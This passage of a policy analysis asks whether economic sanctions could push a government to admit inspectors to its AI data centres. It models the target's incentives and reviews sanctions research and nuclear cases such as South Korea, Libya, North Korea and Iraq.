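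V depends on both the value of supremacy in AI and the chance of achieving it. Suppose, in invented units, that S is 100 and E is 15, with p at 0.8 and a at 0.6 as before. Complying then saves the target 40 units of expected loss, or 25 after subtracting E, so it will comply only if V is below 25. Suppose also that its leaders value supremacy at 1,000. If they see a 2% chance of achieving it through unrestricted development, V is 20 and they admit the inspectors. If they see a 5% chance, V is 50 and they refuse. Raising a to 0.9 would increase the saving to 70 and the threshold to 55, so they would then comply. At a 10% chance, V is 100, and they would refuse even if sanctions for refusing and relief for complying were both certain.

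In this example, the leaders change their minds between 2% and 5%, a difference no intelligence agency could measure. A sender could therefore badly misjudge the outcome even if it had calculated its embargo's economic damage exactly.

The hope of an AI boom may weaken the threat further. In discussing the penalties for a broken promise, Patell and Guest note that sums that look very large today could seem trivial after massive AI-driven growth. This applies equally to the losses from an embargo.

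A sender can reduce V by demanding only that the target let others see what it is doing. The target can then continue developing AI, and V shrinks to the value of whatever it would give up because others were watching. Daley thinks the United States and China might accept such limited monitoring to avoid being surprised. He adds that a government expecting a lasting monopoly would have no such incentive, since early warning would help its rivals respond.

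### What inspectors might learn

Even a government with no forbidden project may have a lot to lose from an inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a bargain in which one state could secretly arm and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. Inspections must reveal enough that cheating would probably be caught (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack, or to arm against what it had learned, than to keep the bargain (the security requirement).

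Suppose that the inspecting state needs at least a 70% chance of catching a violation, but any inspection with more than a 50% chance would expose the other side's defences. No level of openness would satisfy both sides, so they would not reach an agreement. If a better method made inspections safe up to 80%, both could accept any level between 70% and 80%. These numbers are invented, but Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in negotiations with Iraq, between the great powers after the First World War, and between the United States and the Soviet Union. The arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The three cases aren't a random sample, but they differ enough to show that the problem isn't limited to nuclear weapons or dictatorships.

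Governments may want to hide their weaknesses as much as their strengths. Between the wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and officials feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. A government that had exaggerated its progress in AI would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

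Whether a government accepts inspectors depends heavily on what else they could learn at the sites. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous where the government keeps other secrets at those sites, and less so where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them. American AI companies only partly fit the second description. They are private, but according to Patell and Guest, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all received military AI awards. Daley points out that where military and commercial work share the same chips, someone checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

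The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, are probably the largest commercial item in E. If a rival's inspectors could copy them, the target would lose its lead through the inspection, whatever happened to the sanctions.

More intrusive inspections can make a target government readier to refuse, because they expose more valuable secrets and make the promise of sanctions relief less credible. An inspecting state that has learned where a rival is vulnerable has more to gain from breaking its promise, and the rival knows this before it admits inspectors.

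### Hiding something or protecting something?

When a government refuses inspectors, the sender can't tell which term in the model caused the refusal. Two governments might face the same threat, again with S at 100, p at 0.8 and a at 0.6. The first has a secret project that inspectors would stop, so its V is 60 and its E is 5. The second has no such project but keeps military work and valuable models in its data centres, so its V is 5 and its E is 60. Each would lose 65 by complying and save only 40, so both refuse.

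Officials are likely to treat a government that refuses inspectors as guilty, even if it has other reasons to refuse. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it feared for its regime's security, and that senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Baker and colleagues describe the option of an AI agreement that presumes guilt when a government refuses inspection, which would risk the same mistake. The presumption would be much more reasonable if an innocent government could admit inspectors without losing much.

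The sender could try to overcome both refusals with larger sanctions, but S would have to exceed 162.5. If better inspection equipment cut each government's E by 80%, the cost of compliance would fall to 17 for the innocent government, which would accept, and only to 61 for the one with the secret project, which would still refuse. The sender would know far more than before and could show its allies that the remaining refusal was hard to explain innocently. That might persuade them to support sanctions, which would raise p against the government that was cheating.

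At these values of p and a, lowering E by one unit also does as much as raising S by 2.5 units. The ratio is greatest when the target has little faith in the sender, which is also when larger sanctions are least effective. A bigger embargo would probably need more countries, and their new demands might reduce a. Equipment that leaks less information would tend to increase a, because the inspecting state would learn less that it could exploit.

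### Inspections that reveal less

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how changing the inspection method can save an agreement. The United States first proposed that inspectors could go anywhere at any time, but later realised that it couldn't accept this at its own sites, where Soviet visitors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The final arrangement was narrower. At a Soviet missile factory, the Americans used a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman report that the inspections were good enough, although both sides knew some violations might go undetected.

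Soviet political leaders had also come to see inspections as less dangerous. They concluded that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass the armed forces more than weaken them. A government threatening sanctions may get a similar result if it can persuade the target's political leaders to question their security agencies' warnings about inspections.

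The nearest equivalents for AI are cable taps and power sensors that check computing work without showing it to a person. Baker and colleagues propose that experts from both sides examine the taps in advance, and that both sides physically guard the small groups of computers used for any reruns of declared work. Some of this equipment could be fitted to existing chips. Security features inside the chips could eventually give a more complete account of the work, but a country that imports its chips would have to trust that its foreign supplier had not built in a way to spy.

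A target could also lower E itself by moving military and intelligence work out of the data centres it intended to open and into a closed site. Inspectors would then need some assurance that the closed site was too small for a forbidden training run. They might get that by checking its power supply and counting the chips that went in, without learning what the armed forces did with them.

Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that would report only whether the state had complied. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, which is difficult when the secret is as portable as model weights. Daley proposes that monitoring be "filterable", meaning that the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else, and that the inspected state can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

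He doubts that anyone can do this perfectly against a hostile state. Even summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, especially if an analyst combined the reports with satellite pictures, power data and job advertisements. Future AI systems might extract more from the stored records than today's can. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six verification tasks, but these were far smaller than the task of verifying a national network of data centres.

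Interviews and site visits can be used now, but they are among the hardest methods to limit to relevant information. An interviewer can ask an engineer about a training run and hear about a weapons project, and a visitor will remember the layout of a building. Waiting for better equipment would therefore lower E, but it would also give a government with a secret project more time to finish it.

Investing in inspection methods that leak little sensitive information would also help the sender. A powerful target is unlikely to open its data centres unless the sender opens its own, and the sender has model weights and military programmes to protect. A government may find, as the United States did in the missile negotiations, that it can't accept the inspections it demands of others.

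## How often sanctions have changed weapons policies

Researchers have judged hundreds of past sanctions by whether the target gave way, and their estimates of the success rate range from about 5% to about 50%. Much of the gap comes from how they define success, though they also disagree about what happened in some cases.

### One in three, or one in twenty

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) examined 174 sanctions episodes that began between 1914 and 2000. They split some of these by target, aim or phase, for a total of 204 observations. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sender achieved its goal, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. A product of 9 or more counted as a success. A partly achieved goal (3) with a modest contribution from sanctions (3) therefore counts as a success,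 while a fully achieved goal (4) with a minor contribution (2) does not. By this rule, 70 observations (34%) were successes.

The success rate depends heavily on what the sender demands. Sanctions succeeded 51% of the time when the sender wanted a modest change, such as the release of a political prisoner. When it wanted to weaken the target's military or win some other major policy change, they succeeded in 19 of 62 cases, or about 30%. An earlier edition of the book classed nuclear non-proliferation as a modest change. But a government would see having to open its leading AI laboratories to foreigners as a major change, so the 30% rate is the better starting point.

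The 30% success rate is an average over friendly and hostile targets. Across all goals, sanctions succeeded 46% of the time when sender and target had been on cordial terms and 19% of the time when they had been antagonists. Seven of the nine successes against antagonists involved military force or the threat of it.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, accepted only five of the 40 successes that the book's second edition had found among 115 cases up to 1990. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sanctions or the threat of them preceded the concession, and nothing else explained it better. He attributed 18 of the other cases to military force, including foreign-backed coups. In eight he found no meaningful concession, six were commercial disputes, and in three he could not tell what had decided the outcome.

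Pape thought three of the five were trivial: the Soviet Union released six British prisoners, El Salvador kept three convicted murderers in jail, and Canada kept its embassy in Tel Aviv. In the fourth, Nepal agreed under Indian pressure not to buy Chinese weapons. In the fifth, South Korea cancelled a plant that could have extracted plutonium for bombs. Pape called the causes "quite unclear" and counted this case only because he had no firm evidence for another explanation. Five successes in 115 cases is about 4%, or 6% without the 30 cases that Pape thought did not belong in the data.

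Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the book, replied that she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape stood by his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998).

Both questions are reasonable. Suppose a target would have defied an embargo alone and a military threat alone, but gave way to the two together. Elliott could count this as a success for sanctions, while Pape would probably credit the military threat. A government that is prepared to bomb a data centre should care about Elliott's question, since adding an embargo might make the target give way, while one that hopes to avoid war by using an embargo needs the answer to Pape's.

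Some of Pape's verdicts can be challenged too. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States put financial pressure on Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* lists this as a success of American sanctions, but Pape attributes the withdrawal to a Soviet threat of nuclear attack.

One of Pape's undecided cases bears directly on transparency. In January 1977 Canada stopped shipping uranium to Japan and the European Community until they accepted tighter safeguards on its use, and both signed new agreements about a year later. Pape could not say whether this was a success, because he saw no evidence that either had ever misused Canadian uranium. But a country that imposes sanctions to get transparency wants assurance, which it can get even from a target with nothing to hide. By that standard the embargo seems to have succeeded, though it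 was aimed at friendly trading partners and covered only one material.

The two sides also disagree about whether heavier sanctions work better. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, excluding Iraq, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income, and failed ones 1.6%. After recoding the earlier cases, Pape found no significant relationship between cost and success. Only one of the eight costliest cases was a clear success, and one more was undecided. He also found that sanctions tend to work fairly quickly if they work at all. His successes and undecided cases lasted 14 months on average, compared with 30 months for cases decided by force.

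### Larger databases

The latest release of *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025), the largest collection of sanctions cases, covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. It classifies each outcome as a total success, a partial success, a negotiated settlement, a failure or ongoing. The New York Times (2022) reported that, in an earlier release, those imposing sanctions had completely achieved about 35% of their goals and at least partly achieved about half. Two of the compilers warned that any such scoring involves some subjective judgement.

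Sanctions that are still running make the success rate particularly hard to measure, and there are many of them because governments seldom lift sanctions. Suppose that out of 100 cases, 30 have succeeded, 30 have failed and 40 continue. The success rate is 50% if only finished cases are counted, or 30% if all cases are. Someone who counts a sanction still running after twenty years as a failure will prefer the second figure.

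The Global Sanctions Data Base sorts sanctions into nine categories of objective, none of which covers weapons programmes or inspections, so it gives only indirect evidence about either. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) reports that sanctions over human rights succeed fully or partly about 40% of the time, while those meant to change a specific policy or destabilise a government fail much more often. *The global sanctions data base* (Felbermayr, Yalcin and colleagues) reports that the overall success rate rose until 1995 and then fell.

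Few recent cases resemble the full economic isolation that some draft AI agreements threaten. According to *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), complete trade bans affected 3% of country pairs in the early 1990s but have affected less than 0.1% since 2003. Most modern sanctions freeze money or stop people travelling, and do not target trade.

### The targets that yield before sanctions begin

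The Global Sanctions Data Base leaves out threats. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions data includes them and runs to 2005. The New York Times reported estimates from a similar database, in which the overall success rate is higher when researchers count threats alongside sanctions. This fits Drezner's reasoning that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede early.

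The effect on the statistics can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 governments are considering a nuclear weapon. Eighty of them depend heavily on the sender, and 72 of these drop the idea when it threatens sanctions. The other eight go ahead, as do the 20 governments that don't depend on the sender. The sender imposes sanctions on these 28, and three give up. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will find three successes in 28 cases, or 11%, although 75 of the 100 governments have no weapons programme.

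The sender should not get credit for all 75, because some of the 72 might have dropped the idea anyway. If 40 would have, the threat and the sanctions together changed the decisions of 35 of the other 60 governments, or 58%. The true figure depends on how many of the 72 would have dropped the idea without the threat, which nobody can observe.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) applies this argument to real nuclear programmes. In 1976 the US Congress passed a law cutting off aid to countries that traded in equipment for making bomb material without accepting international inspection of all their nuclear sites, and tougher rules followed. Miller argues that these laws made the threat of American sanctions credible, so leaders began to weigh that risk before starting a programme. The threat should have deterred those who relied on the United States for trade or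 protection. Any government that still went ahead would probably be isolated and have little to lose, so sanctions against it would probably fail.

Nicholas Miller studied the effect of sanctions on nuclear programmes through a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, his own dataset of American sanctions over nuclear proliferation, and detailed case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that, since the late 1970s, sanctions have not stopped nuclear programmes that were already under way, but the threat of them has helped to deter dependent states from starting. According to Brown University's profile, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards.

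Other scholars have mostly accepted the argument. In a roundtable for ISSF, a forum for research on international security, Julia MacDonald was convinced by the evidence in Miller's later book about American sanctions. But the effects of sanctions are hard to separate from those of other changes in the same years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept inspectors, took effect in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed on common restrictions later that decade. Either could have discouraged new programmes.

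Miller also includes military protection in his measure of dependence. An ally may have given up nuclear weapons because it feared losing American troops, and its decision would then be weak evidence of what an embargo would achieve against a country that defends itself.

### Six nuclear programmes

The table compares six governments that the United States pressed over nuclear weapons. The inspectors mostly came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that checks compliance with the NPT.

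| Target | Dependence on the United States | Demand | Offer | Did access follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1970s | Very high: troops, reactors and loans | Cancel a plant for extracting plutonium | Continued protection and help with nuclear power | Yes, at declared sites |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | Very high: arms, trade and reactor fuel | Stop extracting plutonium, and later close a reactor | Continued nuclear supplies and security ties | Yes, but secret work resumed for a time |
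| Pakistan, 1970s–90s | Uneven: aid and arms, with other backers | Give up the means to make bomb material | Aid and military aircraft | Not at the main weapons sites |
| South Africa, 1970s–91 | Moderate: reactor fuel, trade and finance | Join the NPT and, separately, end apartheid | Reactor fuel, and wider relief once apartheid was ending | Yes, after it had dismantled its bombs |
| Libya, 2003 | Little direct trade, but a need for oil investment | Give up nuclear and chemical weapons programmes | An end to sanctions and better relations | Yes, within weeks |
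| North Korea, from 1993 | Almost none; its main partner was China | Freeze and then dismantle its programme | Fuel, power reactors and diplomatic relations | Partly, in two periods |

In January 1976, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States and Canada had threatened to withhold help with its nuclear power industry, and American officials had warned that its alliance with the United States was at risk. South Korea gave way before the threatened sanctions began, and the figures that Pape reproduces show no measurable cost to its economy. The case fits Miller's theory well, but the threat to the alliance may have mattered more than the threat to withhold nuclear help.

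South Korea also joined the NPT in 1975 and admitted inspectors, but in 2004 it disclosed that its scientists had secretly extracted a small amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, but that the weapons programmes they missed were discovered by other governments or abandoned before producing a bomb.

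Taiwan's case shows how much a judgment of success can depend on the date at which the researcher assesses the outcome. In 1976 Taiwan promised to stop extracting plutonium, and Hufbauer and colleagues counted this as a success in the second edition of their book. Pape counted it as a failure because the work went on. The United States won further concessions in the late 1970s, but secret work resumed in the 1980s. The United States had enough leverage throughout those years, but needed an informant to know where to use it. That informant was Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been reporting to the CIA and fled to the United States in 1988. Washington then made Taiwan close the research reactor that could have supplied its plutonium, and the programme ended.

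The United States had less leverage over Pakistan and often preferred not to use it. It cut off most aid in April 1979 because Pakistan was building a plant to enrich uranium. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army. By 1981 it had exempted Pakistan from the nuclear sanctions and offered a $3.2 billion aid package. It cut aid again in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, but by then Pakistan could build a bomb, and it tested several in 1998. Pakistan never joined the NPT, and the IAEA's inspectors could visit some imported reactors but not the enrichment plant.

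The American threat lost its credibility because the United States wanted something else from the target more urgently. Hufbauer and colleagues list conflicting goals like these among the common reasons for weak sanctions. A government that threatens China or the United States over AI would also want that country's help with wars, trade and financial crises, and the target would know it.

### South Africa and Libya: sanctions or something else?

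South Africa built six nuclear weapons while sanctions against it were growing. The United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor in the 1970s and later withheld fuel for its first nuclear power station because the country would not accept full inspections. South Africa enriched its own uranium for the bombs and found fuel for the power station elsewhere.

President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle the weapons soon after he took office in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was receding, so the bombs had lost most of their military purpose. De Klerk was also preparing to negotiate an end to white rule, and his government might not have wanted its successor to inherit nuclear weapons. These explanations fit the timing better than the fuel embargo, because South Africa had already overcome it.

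Sanctions probably had an indirect effect. Iacoviello credits them with helping to end apartheid, and a government that hoped to rejoin the world economy had good reason to give up its bombs at the same time. Yet the main conditions for lifting America's wider sanctions concerned apartheid. President George H. W. Bush lifted most of those sanctions on 10 July 1991, the day South Africa joined the NPT, but Pauly presents evidence that South African leaders had not expected giving up the weapons to bring relief while apartheid lasted.

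South Africa then gave the IAEA unusually wide access, including to old production records and undeclared sites. In 1993 it disclosed that it had once had nuclear weapons. This openness was easier because the weapons were gone. A country that opened its data centres while its best AI systems were still running would have much more to protect.

Libya is better evidence for sanctions. The UN imposed them in 1992 because Libya would not hand over two men suspected of bombing Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. Libya surrendered them in 1999, and Pape had thought sanctions might plausibly obtain this concession. American sanctions stayed in place and kept out American companies that could have helped modernise Libya's oil fields. In December 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Hufbauer and colleagues cite the promise of sanctions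 relief as an important inducement in both decisions.

Gaddafi may also have feared an invasion. Libyan envoys approached Britain in March 2003, shortly before the United States invaded Iraq, and that October American and British officials had a ship carrying nuclear equipment to Libya diverted to Italy. Pape credits force when a concession comes long after sanctions but soon after a military threat, unless the target's leaders credibly said otherwise at the time. However, Martin Indyk, an American diplomat who took part in secret talks with Libya in 1999, later said that Libya had offered to give up its weapons programmes then. If he was right, sanctions had made Libya want a bargain years before the Iraq war, and the war may have hastened the deal.

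The terms were also unusually clear. American, British and IAEA experts entered Libya within weeks, and in January 2004 they flew out the most sensitive equipment. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions that year. But in 2011 NATO aircraft supported a rebellion in which Gaddafi died, and North Korean officials have since pointed to Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. The bargain had held for seven years, so a government facing sanctions later would have to decide how long relief must last to make disarming worth the risk.

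### North Korea and the use of rewards

Hufbauer and colleagues note that long-standing US sanctions had already cut almost all commercial ties with North Korea, and that China, South Korea and other governments were reluctant to impose harsh sanctions themselves. With very little trade left that it could threaten to stop, the United States had to offer something new.

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring in return for two power reactors and regular shipments of fuel oil. The dispute had started over access to two sites where the IAEA suspected North Korea had hidden nuclear waste, and the agreement postponed their inspection. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. Another agreement brought them back in 2007, but North Korea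 expelled them again in 2009.

The rewards therefore produced real but narrow transparency. Inspectors could confirm that known equipment had stopped, but other work continued where they could not go. Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2020) say in *From Crisis to Opportunity* that policy towards North Korea had limited success when it included economic and political incentives. By 2020, nearly three decades of sanctions had not stopped North Korea from producing bomb material or developing longer-range missiles.

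Miller (2019) recommends making future bargains more attractive by offering prompt and meaningful sanctions relief, backed if necessary by government export credits and clear rules about which business is allowed. Banks may avoid a country long after sanctions officially end. Miller also suggests putting non-proliferation ahead of other disputes, even if this means lifting sanctions unrelated to nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would need a similar choice, since the US government now treats its chip controls on China as non-negotiable.

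### What this means for a large AI power

Six well-known cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest why access followed sanctions in some and not in others. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for their security. South Africa's leaders had lost most of their interest in nuclear weapons, and Libya's thought their weapons program was more useful as something to trade. None of these reasons applies to the United States or China today, since both can defend themselves and regard leadership in AI as a major national goal.

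Miller's results are also discouraging because both countries already have large AI programmes. His evidence for success comes from states that decided not to start weapons programmes. Threatening a government that has already built data centres, hired engineers and promised its public a lead in AI is closer to the cases in which he found that sanctions failed.

The United States and China are also much larger, relative to any possible sender, than the usual target of sanctions. In the median case that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the sender's economy was nearly 105 times as large as the target's. The rest of the world combined has an economy only about three times as large as America's and five times as large as China's. The researchers found little change in the success rate even when the sender's economy was no more than ten times as large, so relative size may not decide the outcome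 by itself. Still, they advise senders not to expect the usual results against very large targets that are "strong, stable, hostile, and autocratic". China fits that description for most likely senders. The United States fits less of it, and sanctions against democracies succeeded 47% of the time in their data, compared with 28% for autocracies. But those democracies were mostly much smaller than the countries sanctioning them.

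The few sanctions against large states give little reason to expect success. Arab oil producers imposed an embargo on the United States in 1973 over its support for Israel. The second edition of Hufbauer and colleagues' book called it a success, but Pape found that the United States had refused to change its policy. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the 2022 and 2023 sanctions on Russia reduced its trade with the countries imposing them by about 24% relative to its trade with others. Trade with China, India and Turkey became easier at the same time, which may have offset much of the loss. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that scholars almost universally expected the sanctions to do serious economic damage but not to make Russia leave Ukraine.

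Extrapolating from small nuclear states could also make an AI embargo look weaker than it would be. A country can be largely self-reliant in food and energy and still need foreign help to make advanced chips. The United States had this kind of leverage over South Korea through nuclear power. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civilian nuclear programmes attract monitoring and leave the countries that have them more exposed to sanctions. A country whose AI industry runs on imported chips may be exposed in the same way, even if its total trade is hard to disrupt.

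The demand could also be smaller for AI. Most of these governments had to give up a weapon or the means to make one, whereas a country worried about secret AI could ask only to see what the target was doing. None of the datasets here separates out sanctions imposed solely to get that kind of access. A success rate of 5% or 30% is therefore a reason for modest expectations about the United States and China, but it is much too crude to use as a forecast.

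The nuclear record is a better guide to countries that rely on another state for both chips and defence and have not yet started a secret AI project. For them, the nearest precedent is the 1976 American law that made aid conditional on inspections before most of the countries it might affect had nuclear work to hide. A chip supplier could announce a similar rule now, while buyers' data centres are still under construction.

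## Iraq, 1990 to 2003: inspections under a full embargo

Iraq is the closest case to a test of whether an embargo can get inspectors into a country that does not want them. From 1990 to 2003 it was under the most comprehensive sanctions the United Nations had ever imposed. In 1991 the Security Council promised in writing to lift much of the embargo once inspectors confirmed that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq got rid of its banned weapons but never convinced the United States that it had, and an American-led coalition invaded in March 2003.

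### The terms of the embargo

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the Security Council adopted Resolution 661, which banned almost all trade with Iraq and cut it off from foreign finance. Iraq was very vulnerable because it depended on oil exports and imported about 70% of its food, medicine and farm chemicals. It still stayed in Kuwait until a coalition army drove it out in early 1991. Pauly's chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*, in *The Art of Coercion*, uses captured recordings of President Saddam Hussein's meetings to describe the Iraqi side. In October 1990 Saddam told a Soviet visitor that the American "siege" would go on whether or not he withdrew.

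After the war the UN Security Council kept the embargo and gave it a new purpose. Its *Resolution 687 (1991)* demanded that Iraq give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and all its work towards nuclear weapons. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held and where. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, including any that Iraq had left off its list, and the IAEA would do the same for nuclear sites.

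The resolution set separate conditions for lifting each part of the embargo. The ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council had approved a compensation fund for war damage and agreed that Iraq had taken all the disarmament steps. For most goods going into Iraq, the Council promised only to review the ban every 60 days in light of Iraq's "policies and practices". The ban on arms and weapons materials would stay until the Council decided otherwise, whatever the inspectors found. This arrangement was sensible in principle, because the Council could use the oil embargo to press Iraq to disarm and lift it when Iraq complied, while keeping the arms ban to deny it weapons.

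Its weak point was the phrase about Council agreement. The embargo had no end date, so lifting it required a Council vote, which any of the five permanent members could veto. If inspectors satisfied France, Russia, China and Britain but not the United States, Iraq still could not sell its oil. The chance of relief, *a* in the earlier model, therefore depended largely on the United States.

### Which pressure worked when

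Iraq faced both an embargo and the threat of attack, so it takes some care to tell which of them led it to grant inspectors access in a given case. The table lists the main changes in access alongside the pressure on Iraq at the time. The events come mostly from UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* and a White House list in Fox News' *Timeline detailing history of efforts to obtain weapons inspections in Iraq*. The last column is a judgement.

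| Date | Change in access | Pressure at the time | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | Iraq admits inspectors but hides much of its past work | Full embargo, and a ceasefire that a breach would void | Fear of renewed war, with the embargo helping |
| July 1992 | Inspectors gain access to the agriculture ministry after a three-week standoff | Full embargo, and a threat of enforcement | The threat of force |
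| January 1993 | Iraq lets UNSCOM's aircraft fly in again | Full embargo, and allied air strikes | The air strikes |
| November 1993 | Iraq accepts permanent monitoring | Full embargo, and hints of relief | The embargo |
| August 1995 | Iraq discloses far more about its past weapons | Full embargo, with no new threat | A defection |
| February 1998 | Iraq opens presidential palaces, with diplomats present | Embargo with oil sales allowed, and a threat of air strikes | The threat of force |
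| August to December 1998 | Iraq stops cooperating and the inspectors leave | The same embargo, then air strikes | Loss of hope that sanctions would end |
| 1999 to mid-2002 | No UN weapons inspections | A leaking embargo, and occasional bombing | Neither pressure was enough |
| November 2002 | Inspectors return with wider rights | A narrower embargo, and an invasion force gathering | The threat of invasion |

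When threatened with force, Iraq usually gave in to one specific demand within weeks, such as entry to a building. The embargo seems to have produced only one major concession mostly by itself, Iraq's acceptance of permanent monitoring, which took two years.

The Council approved the monitoring plan in Resolution 715 in October 1991, but Iraq called it unlawful. Iraq accepted the plan on 26 November 1993, hoping that the Council would lift the sanctions in return, according to MEES's *Iraq Accepts Security Council Resolution 715* (1993), a report in an oil industry weekly. Iraq was still under military pressure. The United States had fired cruise missiles at Baghdad that June, though over a plot to kill former President George H. W. Bush. But Iraq had kept refusing monitoring after that attack and the January air strikes, and it accepted after months of talks in which sanctions relief seemed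 possible.

In *Foreign Affairs*, the sanctions scholars Lopez and Cortright (2004) credit the embargo with Iraq's acceptance of the UN monitoring plan. They report that in 1992 Iraqi leaders made their acceptance conditional on concrete assurances from UN officials that sanctions would end. Accepting the plan was a large concession, since from 1994 the UN had cameras and chemical sensors in Iraqi plants, aircraft overhead and more than 100 inspectors who could arrive without notice.

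Iraq got nothing for complying. France and Russia proposed that the Security Council issue a statement noting Iraq's compliance, but the United States and Britain blocked even that. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM, had to tell the Iraqis that they would get full sanctions relief or none. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait, hoping to trade their withdrawal for an end to sanctions. The United States sent its own forces, the Council demanded that he pull back, and he did.

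### Disarmed, with no proof

Iraq's difficulties with the inspectors began with its own decisions in 1991. According to Pauly, Saddam first ordered his scientists to restart work on enriching uranium, then changed his mind because Resolution 687 carried a threat of renewed force. On the advice of Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law who ran his weapons programmes, he decided to let inspectors in but admit only what they already knew. In September IAEA inspectors found a large store of nuclear documents and refused to hand them over, so Iraqi officials kept the inspectors in a car park for four days.

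By then Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with the records that could have proved it had done so. *Misreading Intentions*, a 2006 CIA review obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), attributes this to panic at how intrusive the inspections were. Iraqi leaders expected inspectors to leave soon if they found nothing. In one case, a team under Mahdi Obeidi, the head of Iraq's centrifuge programme, stripped a laboratory to its frame, removed the topsoil and rebuilt the laboratory as a copy with no trace of enriched uranium. Such thorough concealment removes evidence of disarmament along with evidence of guilt.

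Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes a problem that Iraq had created by lying in its earlier declarations. Revealing more about its old programmes would expose the lies and make other governments less willing to lift sanctions, but saying nothing would leave gaps in its accounts, which would keep the sanctions in place. In May 1995 Saddam's advisers were discussing how to account for 17 tons of biological material that Iraq had already destroyed, without admitting how advanced the programme had been or that Iraq had loaded biological agents into warheads.

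Three months later Kamel fled to Jordan and told inspectors and American intelligence officers what he knew. Within a week Iraqi officials had listed the programmes he could describe, marking those they had declared. Iraq then admitted the undeclared ones, including the biological warheads and an attempt in 1990 to build a nuclear bomb in six months. An Iraqi security officer hinted that the inspectors might look at Kamel's chicken farm, where officials had stacked boxes of documents to put the blame on him. Iraq made these admissions because its secrets were already out. Nobody had tightened the embargo or threatened an attack that month.

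The disclosures were largely genuine, but they badly hurt Iraq. The CIA review, quoted in Time, found that Iraq's "clumsy but genuine" moves towards openness seemed to confirm that it could hide things. UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had concealed its programmes, which took inspectors to security offices and presidential palaces.

Saddam was least willing to open those places. Coe and Vaynman explain that the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding weapons work, also guarded Saddam himself. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. Coe and Vaynman find that nearly all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved such sites. Others have argued that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons, but Pauly found no new evidence for that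 in the recordings.

Iraqi officials were afraid as well. Braut-Hegghammer argues that Saddam could not fully control them. In Pauly's summary of her argument, they worried that a new admission, even an authorised one, would anger him. Pauly thinks this puts too much blame on the Iraqi government, because the governments imposing the sanctions gave it little reason to expect that telling the truth would help it.

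### When relief stopped being believable

In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, although Resolution 687 promised to lift the embargo on Iraqi exports on that condition. She also called for a new government in Baghdad. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made Saddam's overthrow official US policy. Ekéus said afterwards that his strategy needed a credible promise to lift sanctions, and that American leaders could not keep one for political reasons.

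The earlier model shows how much damage this did. Since the sanctions were already in force, Iraq's leaders could treat them as certain if they refused, so *p* was 1. The condition for complying, S(p − (1 − a)) > V + E, then shrinks to

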